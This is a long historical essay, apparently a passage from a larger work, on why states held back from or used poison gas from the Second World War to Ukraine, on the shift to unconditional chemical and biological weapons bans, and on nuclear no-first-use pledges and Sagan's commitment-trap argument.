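Churchill's advisers studied the use of gas against Germany and rejected it. They listed every German city with more than 100,000 people, and Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser, calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles. But they did not think gas would decide the war or shorten it much. It would take bombers away from more effective attacks, and Germany might retaliate against England, other parts of Europe and Allied prisoners of war. Churchill gave way on 29 July, complaining that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". In the surviving accounts, the objections to gas were mostly about military results.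 His planners had also considered anthrax and thought it might have a major effect, but Britain depended on American supplies and would not have enough until well into 1945.

### The American debate about Japan, 1945

Japan could hardly have retaliated if the Americans had used gas in the Pacific. By mid-1945 the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan 7,500, and Japan lacked the air superiority to deliver its gas beyond its home islands. Even so, the risk of German gas attacks in Europe long held the Americans back. In December 1943, after more than 3,400 American casualties in four days on the island of Tarawa, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked the army to start using gas. The army's Operations Division replied that Germany might take this as an excuse to use gas against the coming landings in France. Early in 1945 General George Marshall,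 the army's chief of staff, considered using gas in the attack on Okinawa. He later said that the army didn't use it mainly because the British feared a last German gas attack.

Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that reason. Three weeks later Marshall told Stimson that gas could sicken the last Japanese defenders until "the fight would be taken out of them", and that it was no crueller than phosphorus and flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason to rule out any kind of gas against Japan itself. The share of Americans opposed to gassing Japan also fell, from 75 per cent in September 1944 to 54 per cent in June 1945, according to polls cited by the National WWII Museum.

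Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, objected to Marshall's proposal to use gas against Japan because Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. Roosevelt had died in April, but to use gas first, his successor, Harry Truman, would have had to reverse the promise publicly or invent a Japanese breach. A secret army report considered inventing a breach but doubted that the United States could hide its decision for long "under the cloak of a framed incident". Marshall apparently never took his proposal to Truman. He thought gas would be useful but did not call it necessary, and the invasion plans did not depend on it. Japan surrendered before the question came up again. American Heritage suggests that Truman might have given in if the fighting had continued into the winter.

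### Why the promise held

Fear of retaliation explains the restraint more than anything else does. It strongly influenced Germany in 1943 and 1944 and the British chiefs of staff in July 1944, and it kept the United States from using gas against Japan while Germany could still strike at the Allies in Europe. Within weeks of that danger ending, senior American officers argued for using gas. But nobody used it in the three months that followed, so fear can't be the whole explanation.

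Poor preparation mattered more at the start of the war. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the newest German agents were not ready for delivery when the war began. Quick victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then gave Germany less reason to concentrate on gas. Some historians consider unreadiness a principal cause of restraint on both sides. Schmidt disagrees about the Allies, and the plans of 1940 support him, since British leaders considered using gas first even though Britain was badly prepared. Unreadiness also increases the fear of retaliation, because an army without protective clothing would suffer more from it.

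Most armies also disliked gas. Its effect depended on the weather, and it slowed attacking troops, who had to cross the ground it had contaminated. Kleber and Birdsell describe an American operations officer in the First World War who demanded a written assurance that gas would not cause a single casualty on his own side. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, thought high explosive more effective "pound for pound". This attitude, which Legro would call part of military culture, probably did as much as the law to defeat Churchill's 1944 proposal to use gas.

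Leaders' personal feelings explain the least, except in the American case, where Roosevelt's known hatred of gas discouraged planners from proposing it. Churchill had no aversion to gas. Hitler's government murdered people with it, and by Ambros's account Hitler was ready to argue for tabun, though he is often said to have disliked gas because mustard gas temporarily blinded him in 1918.

The side that most wanted to use gas was usually losing, as Britain was in 1940 and Germany in 1944, and was therefore poorly placed to withstand retaliation with gas. The winning side had less need of it. This probably made restraint on gas more durable than restraint on bombing cities, which Britain saw as its only way of attacking Germany directly.

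The promises had some effect on the Allied side. The director of home defence in 1940 and Leahy in 1945 cited them when arguing against superiors or colleagues. There is much less evidence that Germany's 1939 promise restrained Germany. Kleber and Birdsell report that its High Command worried about foreign opinion, but doubt that this would have mattered much if gas had looked useful.

### Bari and the danger of stockpiles

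An army that threatened to retaliate quickly had to keep gas near the front, where an accident could look like an attack. In the autumn of 1943 the American ship *John Harvey* carried 2,000 mustard bombs to Bari, a crowded port in southern Italy, for retaliation if Germany used gas first. According to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), so few people knew about the cargo that the port gave the ship no priority for unloading. It was still waiting on the evening of 2 December, when German aircraft attacked. Burning debris set the ship on fire and it exploded, killing everyone aboard who knew what it carried. The mustard mixed with the oil on the water, where hundreds of men were swimming.

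Hospital staff didn't know they were treating gas victims and left them in their soaked clothes. Mustard gas caused 628 known casualties among servicemen and merchant seamen, 69 of whom died within two weeks, but nobody counted the civilian casualties.

Doctors began to suspect an unknown German gas, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and headquarters in Algiers sent Lieutenant Colonel Stewart Alexander, a medical officer trained in chemical warfare, to investigate. He confirmed that it was mustard gas. The Naval Historical Society of Australia recounts that a bomb casing from the harbour bed had American markings. Identifying the gas took almost a week.

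For those few days the Allies had gas casualties, a German air raid that could explain them, and a public promise of swift retaliation, but nobody in authority seems to have proposed retaliating. The suspicion stayed among doctors, who asked for an expert, and the decision to use gas belonged to leaders far from Bari who did not want to use it first. The Allies also controlled the harbour where the evidence lay. The German authorities at Freiburg had suppressed similar evidence because the accusation was useful to them, whereas a false accusation at Bari would have started a gas war that the Allies did not want.

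The Allies also suppressed the truth about the mustard gas at Bari, but for a different reason. Churchill insisted on secrecy because he thought the story would help German propaganda. Some victims may have died because the secrecy kept them from getting proper treatment. When the news leaked, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American forces, admitted the accident and repeated that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy did. An early statement might have been safer, because Germany could have taken a secret cargo of mustard bombs as proof that the Allies planned to use gas first.

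The cargo itself can have done little to deter Germany, which was not meant to know about it. The Germans were restrained by their general belief in Allied strength, which they overestimated. Kleber and Birdsell describe American stocks overseas as token amounts, enough for about fourteen days of air attacks in Europe from late 1943, with more to come by air and fast ship. However, Allied planners could not know what the Germans believed, and British intelligence had warned that visible weakness might invite an attack. Some ability to retaliate probably helped maintain restraint, but storing gas secretly on a ship in a crowded harbour added a serious risk for little extra deterrence.

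The accident also came at a fortunate time, in December 1943, when the Allies were winning and had no need of gas. A week of doubt about who had released the gas would have been much more dangerous in the summer of 1940, when Britain expected an invasion and the prime minister was already arguing for using gas first.

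## Poison gas against countries that could not retaliate, and the turn to unconditional bans

The governments that held back from using gas in Europe all faced enemies who could have retaliated with it. Ethiopia in 1935, China in 1937, and Iran for most of its war with Iraq in the 1980s had almost no means of doing so, and all three suffered repeated gas attacks.

### Ethiopia, 1935–1936

Ethiopia joined the Geneva Protocol on 20 September 1935, thirteen days before Italy invaded. Italy had belonged since 1928. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, found no sign that either country had attached a reservation. Reserving a right to retaliate would have meant little to Ethiopia anyway, since it had no gas. Most of its soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals, which made mustard gas especially effective against them.

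Italy had prepared to use gas before the war began. *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt* (Mattioli 2003) describes depots for thousands of gas bombs near Asmara and Mogadishu, and a bomb developed early in 1935 for East African conditions. It held 212 kilograms of mustard gas, burst about 250 metres above the ground and contaminated a strip at least 500 metres long. Italian aircraft first dropped mustard bombs on 22 December 1935, after an Ethiopian counter-offensive drove one Italian division back 60 kilometres. Ras Imru, the Ethiopian commander there, remembered hundreds of his men screaming as blisters covered their feet, hands and faces, and having no answer when his officers asked him what to do.

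Italy used about 300 tonnes of chemical agents in the seven-month war. Gas attacks had killed several thousand Ethiopians by the end of April 1936, according to the historian Angelo Del Boca, whom Mattioli consulted. A Soviet estimate is higher, at 15,000 of the Ethiopian army's 50,000 casualties, but it includes the injured. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that aircraft had sprayed mustard gas over the country like rain. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, accepted the claim about spraying in a 1971 study, but Mattioli and several Italian historians reject it. Bombs that burst high in the air may well have looked like spraying from below.

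Italy at first denied using gas. It then told the League that Ethiopians had tortured and beheaded prisoners and fired dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body. It argued that the Protocol did not forbid using gas in reprisal for such crimes. Some of the accusations were probably true, because both armies committed atrocities. The legal argument also had some basis, since a reprisal need not repeat the violation it answers and the Protocol did not mention reprisals.

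The League committee handling the dispute decided that the argument could not justify gas. In its legal volume, SIPRI supports that decision by noting that other states had formally reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. Few would have made such a reservation if they thought any war crime by an enemy would release them from the ban. SIPRI admits that this isn't conclusive, because governments sometimes write reservations merely to be safe.

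The dates of Mussolini's orders show more clearly that Italy's claim of reprisal was a pretext. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross in the war, quotes the reasons he gave his generals. On 27 October 1935 he approved gas "as ultima ratio to overcome enemy resistance", and on 16 December "for supreme reasons of defence". He did not mention the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, six days after the first mustard attack. Italy also forbade its war correspondents to report the gas attacks, although the purpose of a reprisal is to show the enemy what it must stop doing. It kept dropping gas on Ethiopian resistance fighters until 1939.

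Mussolini did worry about how other countries would react. According to Mattioli, Italy paused the gas attacks for a few days whenever foreign protests grew loud, and resumed them when the protests died down. Mussolini feared that the League would extend its sanctions to oil, or that Britain would close the Suez Canal to his troopships. Either step could have punished Italy in a way that Ethiopia could not. But Britain and France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany, and the League lifted its sanctions in July 1936.

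### China, 1937–1945

Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the treaty did not bind it in China. In October 1937 its army set up a laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well the Chinese could protect themselves against gas. SIPRI thinks the army must soon have learned that they had hardly any protection. According to Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, many Japanese field commanders at first resisted using gas, which they thought demeaning and possibly addictive. By the spring of 1938 Chinese resistance had become so strong that the commanders used gas routinely.

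Much of this gas was an irritant. In one engagement in July 1938, Japanese troops lit 18,000 smoke candles containing irritants along nine kilometres of front to cover an infantry assault. After the war, Japanese officers readily admitted using irritants and said that international law allowed them because they caused neither death nor permanent injury. The officers denied using anything worse, but an army directive of May 1939 ordered units to use "special material yellow", a code name for mustard gas or lewisite, another blistering agent, and to study its value in the field.

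The best-documented attack came in October 1941, when Chinese troops broke into the Japanese positions around Ichang, on the Yangtze. The Japanese stopped them with mustard gas and lewisite. The Chinese reported 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal. China accused Japan of between 800 and 900 gas attacks in all, though its totals cover different periods and American intelligence officers could not check them. In one report, the Japanese accused the Chinese of firing gas shells in September 1938, but SIPRI suspects that any such shells were captured Japanese ones.

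In July 1941, three months before Ichang, the Japanese army's chief of staff had expressly forbidden troops moving into southern French Indochina to use gas. The historian quoted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) presumes that the chief of staff feared retaliation by Western countries. The same high command allowed gas against another opponent that year. The comparison is imperfect because the troops entering Indochina met little resistance and had less need of gas. But Japan also avoided using gas on British and American troops later, when it was fighting them hard.

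### Roosevelt's warning of June 1942

China tried to get another country to threaten retaliation on its behalf. In the spring of 1942 its foreign minister, T. V. Soong, brought the American under secretary of state a telegram reporting new gas attacks in the eastern province of Chekiang. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)* records that the Chinese wanted a threat like the one Churchill had just made to Germany on behalf of the Soviet Union, "couched in sternest tones".

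In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, the president warned that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other ally, his government would treat this as an attack on the United States. He promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure". The condition was unusual because Japan was already using gas. Roosevelt overlooked the earlier attacks and gave Japan a chance to stop, but he did not say how much more gas would count as persisting.

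Japan did persist, and the United States never retaliated in kind. SIPRI cites contemporary reports of gas attacks up to November 1943, and a later American army survey covered incidents up to May 1945.

American preparations for gas warfare still lagged behind the plans in the summer of 1944, and the fear of a German gas attack in Europe applied here too. Moon adds that the warning was meant partly to hold the alliance together. China and the Soviet Union were complaining bitterly that their allies had not opened a second front in Europe and could not mount a large operation on the Asian mainland. Issuing a threat required fewer resources than sending an army, and it served this purpose even if no one carried it out.

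Weak evidence is a less convincing excuse for the Allies' silence. In November 1941, American military intelligence told President Roosevelt that the proof of Japanese gas use was conclusive in a few cases, and predicted that Japan would use gas "whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable". In July 1942, a month after Roosevelt's warning, the Chinese ambassador in London submitted a detailed appeal to the Pacific War Council, an Allied body. According to Wakabayashi, Britain, the United States and the other members ignored it. He considers their wartime silence still unexplained.

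After the war, an American prosecutor presented evidence of Japanese gas attacks to the Tokyo war crimes tribunal for two days, then was suddenly sent home. The tribunal heard no more about the attacks. The historian Yuki Tanaka speculated that the Americans dropped the matter because they wanted Japan's research on germ warfare, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*.

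There is little sign that Roosevelt's failure to carry out his threat over China weakened his later threats. He repeated his promise to retaliate in 1943, for every ally, and neither Germany nor Japan used gas against American troops. They could reasonably have believed that he would retaliate for his own soldiers even if he would not for Chinese ones. The failure may have barely harmed the United States, but China gained little from trusting his promise. In September 1944 the American chiefs' advisers were more cautious about the Hebrew Committee's proposed threat to Germany, but Moon does not connect their caution with China.

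### Iraq and Iran, 1983–1988

Iraq had joined the Protocol in 1931 with a reservation much like Britain's, and Iran had joined in 1929 without one. Iraq used mustard gas heavily from 1983, mainly against Iranian infantry offensives, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. It later told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin, in total more than eight times what Italy used in Ethiopia. After the war, Iran acknowledged that it had developed its own chemical capability in the last years of fighting. UN investigators saw Iraqi soldiers with gas injuries but never established that Iran had caused them.

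For years Iraq denied using chemical weapons. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used them but said that Iran had used them first. If true, this would have released Iraq from its pledge under the terms of its reservation. No UN investigation supported the claim. As in Ethiopia, the excuse came after the decision to use gas, and in Iraq's case only after four years of published findings against it.

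In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, and killed thousands of civilians. The Trench explains that the Protocol was a contract that bound its parties only "as between themselves". It did not protect colonies, insurgents or a government's own citizens, and none of them could make a government keep a bargain by threatening to end it.

The Security Council condemned the use of gas, and in 1986 it named Iraq, but it imposed no penalty.

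Countries do not always use gas when nothing deters them. SIPRI notes that in many colonial wars after 1945, one side could have used lethal gas without fear of retaliation but did not, even though it was often doubtful that the Protocol applied.

### Giving up the right to retaliate

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, which left it free to retaliate with them. He also renounced any use of biological weapons, even in reply to a biological attack, and said the United States would destroy its stocks of them.

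Nixon could go further in renouncing biological weapons than chemical ones because he needed them less. His advisers doubted that biological weapons were reliable in battle, and they worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it could still retaliate without biological weapons of its own. A country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally would have given up more by making the same promise.

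The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, turned this approach into a treaty. Its members promise never, in any circumstances, to develop, make or keep biological weapons. This removed the practical basis for a reciprocity clause, since a state that keeps the promise has no biological weapons to retaliate with. It also contradicted any reservation to the 1925 Protocol that kept a right to retaliate with them. Ireland withdrew its reservations in 1972, and most other states that had made them eventually did the same, including France in 1996 and Russia in 2001.

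SIPRI had meanwhile found another fault in the right to retaliate. Two states could escalate to nerve gas while each sincerely believed it had obeyed the law throughout. Suppose state A thinks the law allows tear gas in war, and state B thinks the law forbids it. A uses tear gas, which B regards as a violation. A reprisal may be somewhat more severe than the original act, so B responds with something deadlier. A believes B has now used prohibited gas first, and replies with something worse still. States did disagree about whether such chemicals were lawful. Japan had thought it could lawfully use irritants in China, and the United States took the same view of the tear gas and herbicides it used in Vietnam.

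Chemical weapons took longer to ban outright because more armies thought them useful. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, it kept the right to retaliate with gas. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised not to use chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", once a treaty banning them came into force. The United States had just defeated Iraq without using gas, and Iraq had not used its large chemical arsenal on the battlefield. Iraq's earlier chemical attacks on Iran had also shown how much a determined government could get away with under the old rules.

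The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its members agree "never under any circumstances" to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they may not attach reservations to its articles. It also settles SIPRI's problem with irritants by allowing police to use tear gas but banning its use as a method of warfare.

Even the unconditional bans allow members to withdraw. A state may leave the Chemical Weapons Convention if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a similar provision. The departing state must give about three months' notice and explain its reasons. Under Germany's 1939 note on gas, a single false report could have ended the promise the same day. Three months gives a government time to check whether a report is true, although a country under heavy gas attack might not feel able to wait.

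### Inspectors, sanctions and air strikes

The 1993 convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons and factories and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another, though none has done so. The convention also promises help to the victims of an attack, such as masks and medical treatment. Ethiopian soldiers in 1935 had no gas, so they needed such help far more than a legal right to use gas in return.

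International bodies can now also investigate accusations. In 1936 the International Committee of the Red Cross had reports from its own delegates in Ethiopia but kept silent, and that July its president said it had not known the truth. In 1987 the United Nations set up a permanent procedure for its secretary-general to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. The OPCW has had its own inspectors for this since 1997, and in 2018 it added a team that can also name those responsible. Individuals may face prosecution too, because the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made the use of poison gas a war crime.

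Punishment is still a political decision. Members can suspend a violator's rights or take the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member, including Russia and the United States, can veto a response.

### Violations of the unconditional bans

The Soviet Union co-sponsored the 1972 convention but broke the ban almost from the start. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed and produced germ weapons and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992.

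Some Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had a hidden programme too. If so, making the promise unconditional did not prevent the suspicion that conditional promises can cause. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban on weapons that states can develop in secret may need verification. A right to retaliate would not have helped much, because the threat of retaliation cannot deter a state that expects to keep its breach hidden. The American response was calmer than it might have been under a reciprocity clause. The United States accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980 but did not restart its own germ weapons programme.

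Syria is the hardest case for the 1993 convention. In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons there a "red line". A year later, before Syria had joined the convention, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Obama prepared air strikes but did not order them. He instead accepted a Russian offer under which Syria joined the convention and gave up most of its stockpile, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Roosevelt also did not carry out a threat he had made on other people's behalf, but he got no disarmament in return.

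Syria kept some of its chemical weapons and went on using gas. Investigators held its government responsible for further sarin and chlorine attacks, including those at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018. Russia vetoed an extension of the first investigating body that had blamed Syria. The United States responded to the 2017 attack with cruise missiles, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes in 2018. These strikes resembled traditional reprisals, except that outsiders carried them out and used conventional weapons. Reports of gas attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, though by then the government was also winning the war. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has let inspectors look for what he had hidden.

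In Ukraine the accusations mostly concern irritants, the agents that Japan had called lawful. In November 2024, and again in February and June 2025, the OPCW reported finding CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected from its front line. It had not been asked to identify who was responsible. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies made the same accusation and described Russian use as widespread. Ukraine had by then counted about 9,000 chemical attacks since 2022, and the Dutch linked at least three deaths directly to them. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons itself.

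Few people seem to have died from the gas alone, but those deaths understate its effect. Ukrainian soldiers say that Russian drones drop gas grenades into their trenches to drive them into the open, where other weapons can kill them. SIPRI made the same point about Vietnam in 1973. Because irritants can be lethal when combined with ordinary firepower, states that wanted a firm ban insisted on including them. Ukraine has asked for investigations, protective equipment and sanctions. It has not claimed a right to reply with gas, which it may not do as a member of the convention.

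## Pledges not to use nuclear weapons first

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has accepted a ban on nuclear weapons like the one on gas, and none has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits them. Some have instead pledged "no first use", a promise to use nuclear weapons only if an enemy uses them first. Britain and Germany made much the same bargain about gas in 1939. Other nuclear-armed states have made a narrower promise, not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.

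### The wording of four promises

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" (*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1964), so only an enemy's nuclear attack would release it from the promise. China did not wait for the other nuclear powers to do the same, though it proposed a summit at which they would all renounce the use of nuclear weapons. China gave up little by making the promise, because it had barely any means of attacking the United States or the Soviet Union and no hope of surviving their retaliation.

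The wording of China's pledge has hardly changed. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (April 2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that China will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It noted that none of the other four nuclear powers recognised by that treaty has made the same commitment. China also promises unconditionally not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. It sent the other four powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994 and raised the idea again in 2024, but there is still no such treaty.

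In a message to the UN General Assembly in June 1982, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", with immediate effect (Brezhnev 1982, *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*). He set no explicit condition, but he wrote that people had a right to expect the other nuclear states to reciprocate, and that Soviet policy would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act". Like Jagow's "expectation" of 1916, this wording left room to withdraw the promise. NATO did not reciprocate, because it relied on the threat of first use to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

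Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge in its military doctrine of November 1993, when its army was falling apart and no enemy had used a nuclear weapon. This fits a general pattern described in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*, in which states facing an enemy with stronger conventional forces tend to threaten first use, while states with the stronger forces are freer to renounce it. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows it to answer even a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territory.

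India's prime minister announced no first use after the nuclear tests of May 1998, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). The official text is a summary issued by India's Prime Minister's Office (2003). It said India would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", and that its reply would be "massive". But it also kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a "major attack" with biological or chemical weapons. Such retaliation would be first use of nuclear weapons, and the summary does not define "major". The same exception weakens India's promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. The 2003 text appears to remain official policy, although the defence minister said in 2019 that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

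The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has given assurances to states without them. The April 1995 version, which Sagan (2000) quotes in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, covered non-nuclear members of the NPT unless they attacked the United States, its forces or its allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state". In 2010 the Obama administration dropped that exception and said the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members that were complying with their non-proliferation obligations. A state can therefore lose its protection without attacking anyone, if Washington decides that it is breaking the treaty. The administration also reserved the right to adjust the assurance if biological weapons became more dangerous. The Biden administration repeated the basic assurance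 in 2022, and the Trump administration does not appear to have published a replacement.

### Why nobody can check such a pledge in peacetime

Missiles kept for retaliation can also strike first. Stocks of gas posed the same problem, but an army had to train and equip its troops before it could fight in gas, whereas a nuclear attack could be over in an hour.

A government can offer some evidence that its pledge is sincere by storing its warheads apart from its missiles, or by building forces that could survive an attack, so that it does not need to launch quickly. But it can later mount the warheads on the missiles, and it could also use survivable forces to strike first. China says that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert", which they raise on orders when the country is under nuclear threat, and that it is improving its early warning and "rapid response". Such systems would let China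 launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. If it launched on a false warning, it would use nuclear weapons first while believing that it had kept its pledge. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not remove this danger, because people can also believe a false alarm.

American officials have publicly doubted China's pledge. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2020 that he could "drive a truck" through it. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Defense Department judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command, and that it might also do so if defeat over Taiwan gravely endangered Communist Party rule. China rejects these judgements, but some Chinese experts have also questioned the pledge. The South China Morning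 Post's *China backs no first use nuclear policy* reports that Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, called for a review of it.

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) studied how adversaries reacted to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. It found that adversaries believed a pledge only if relations were already fairly good or the pledging state's forces could not carry out a first strike against them. If this is right, a pledge reassures a rival mainly when the rival has other reasons to feel safe.

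### Soviet war plans after 1982

Western governments got a rare chance to compare a no-first-use pledge with military plans when East Germany joined West Germany in 1990. The East German army had destroyed many of its most sensitive papers, but the German Defence Ministry still obtained about 25,000 documents. A full translation of the ministry's report appears alongside Békés and Kramer (1992) in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*. Armies of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had rehearsed nuclear strikes in numerous exercises, sometimes in response to an attack and sometimes as a surprise first strike. In a 1980 exercise, one group of Soviet and East German armies had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons to use.

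That exercise took place before the pledge, and there is less evidence from afterwards. At an exercise in 1983, the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, said that a future war would continue until the enemy's total defeat, so planners had to consider "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction". He did not say who would use it first. The exercise papers contain no plans for nuclear use for some time after 1981. Such plans reappear in 1988, and one exercise in 1989 included plans to use 76 nuclear weapons against the border areas of Schleswig-Holstein, in West Germany. The pledge could explain the gap, but the gap begins before the pledge, and the papers the East Germans destroyed may include some from those years. The East Germans also knew Soviet nuclear plans only from exercises, and the ministry found nothing about how the Soviet leadership would have decided whether to use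 nuclear weapons.

The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) describes Warsaw Pact plans to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly because NATO was about to. The planning papers it cites as evidence date from 1977 and 1978, before Moscow made its pledge, so they do not show that Moscow broke it. They do show how Moscow might have broken it without meaning to, because an army that strikes to forestall an attack believes that the enemy has in effect already begun. East German planners made this more likely by exaggerating the threat. Although their own intelligence service knew that NATO was preparing to defend itself, they added imaginary divisions to the West German army in their exercises.

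In November 1983, during a NATO nuclear command exercise, Soviet forces in East Germany put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. American intelligence records released by the National Security Archive refer to "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". A government would have taken this step whether it feared attack and meant only to retaliate or was about to strike first.

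Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, told American interviewers that the Soviet Union had never intended first use, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government files. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some sign that Soviet leaders dreaded the decision. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet general recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button in a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was really only an exercise. The archives therefore don't support the claim that the pledge was a lie, or that it governed Soviet planning.

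### The commitment trap

The United States, by contrast, hints that it may use nuclear weapons first in response to a chemical or biological attack. It has given up both kinds of weapon, so it cannot retaliate in kind. Since the 1990s its officials have warned of a "devastating" response and declined to say whether it would be nuclear, a policy known as calculated ambiguity.

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 2000 that such hints create a "commitment trap". A threat deters when the harm from the punishment, multiplied by the chance that it will follow, exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain. Hints can make a threat more believable by making it more embarrassing for a president to do nothing, even though they don't change the country's arsenal or the interests it has at stake. But if the enemy attacks anyway, the president is under pressure to use nuclear weapons where he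 would otherwise have used conventional ones.

A nuclear threat can make a chemical attack less likely, but it can also make the president more likely to answer one with nuclear weapons. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack in some crisis, and a 5 per cent chance that the president would respond to it with nuclear weapons. The chance of American nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of an attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 30 per cent, the chance of nuclear use triples to 1.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and Sagan accepts that nobody can measure the real ones. His complaint was that supporters of the policy counted only the reduced chance of a chemical attack.

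Supporters of ambiguity usually cite the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones, but in public he left the possibility open. On 9 January 1991 he warned Saddam Hussein of "a terrible price" for using such weapons, for terrorism or for destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and senior Iraqis later said this was because they feared nuclear retaliation. However, Iraq did set fire to the oil fields and order terrorist attacks, which Bush had also warned against. The United States had also threatened to overthrow the Iraqi government, and Sagan points out that Iraqi officials might rather say they had spared the nation from nuclear war than that they had feared for themselves. He concluded that the effect of the nuclear hints is unknown.

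Bush and his advisers revealed in their memoirs that they had been bluffing. Sagan expected that future presidents would have to make plainer threats to be believed, and he found that officials were already going beyond the agreed wording. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told reporters that under American policy "nuclear weapons will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. In 1996 the American government had signed the protocols of a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone "without any reservations", but it then said that signing did not limit its response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and justified this as belligerent reprisal.

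Sagan's main example of the trap is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. The missiles were already on their way. When American aircraft found them in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He added that because he had said otherwise, doing nothing would increase the risks. He then made a larger threat, promising full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Americas. An accidental launch would have put him under great pressure to keep that promise.

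Sagan's other danger is that a nuclear threat meant to prevent a chemical attack could help to cause one. A leader who fears a nuclear strike on his capital may authorise officers elsewhere to retaliate without him. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein said he had ordered base commanders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if they heard that it had used an atomic bomb on Iraq. In January 1991 American bombers blew up an ammunition store near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked whether it was nuclear. Ten days later a British commando saw another huge bomb explode and reported over an open radio that his side had "just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi officer with similar orders could have made the same mistake and launched a chemical attack.

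### The case for ambiguity

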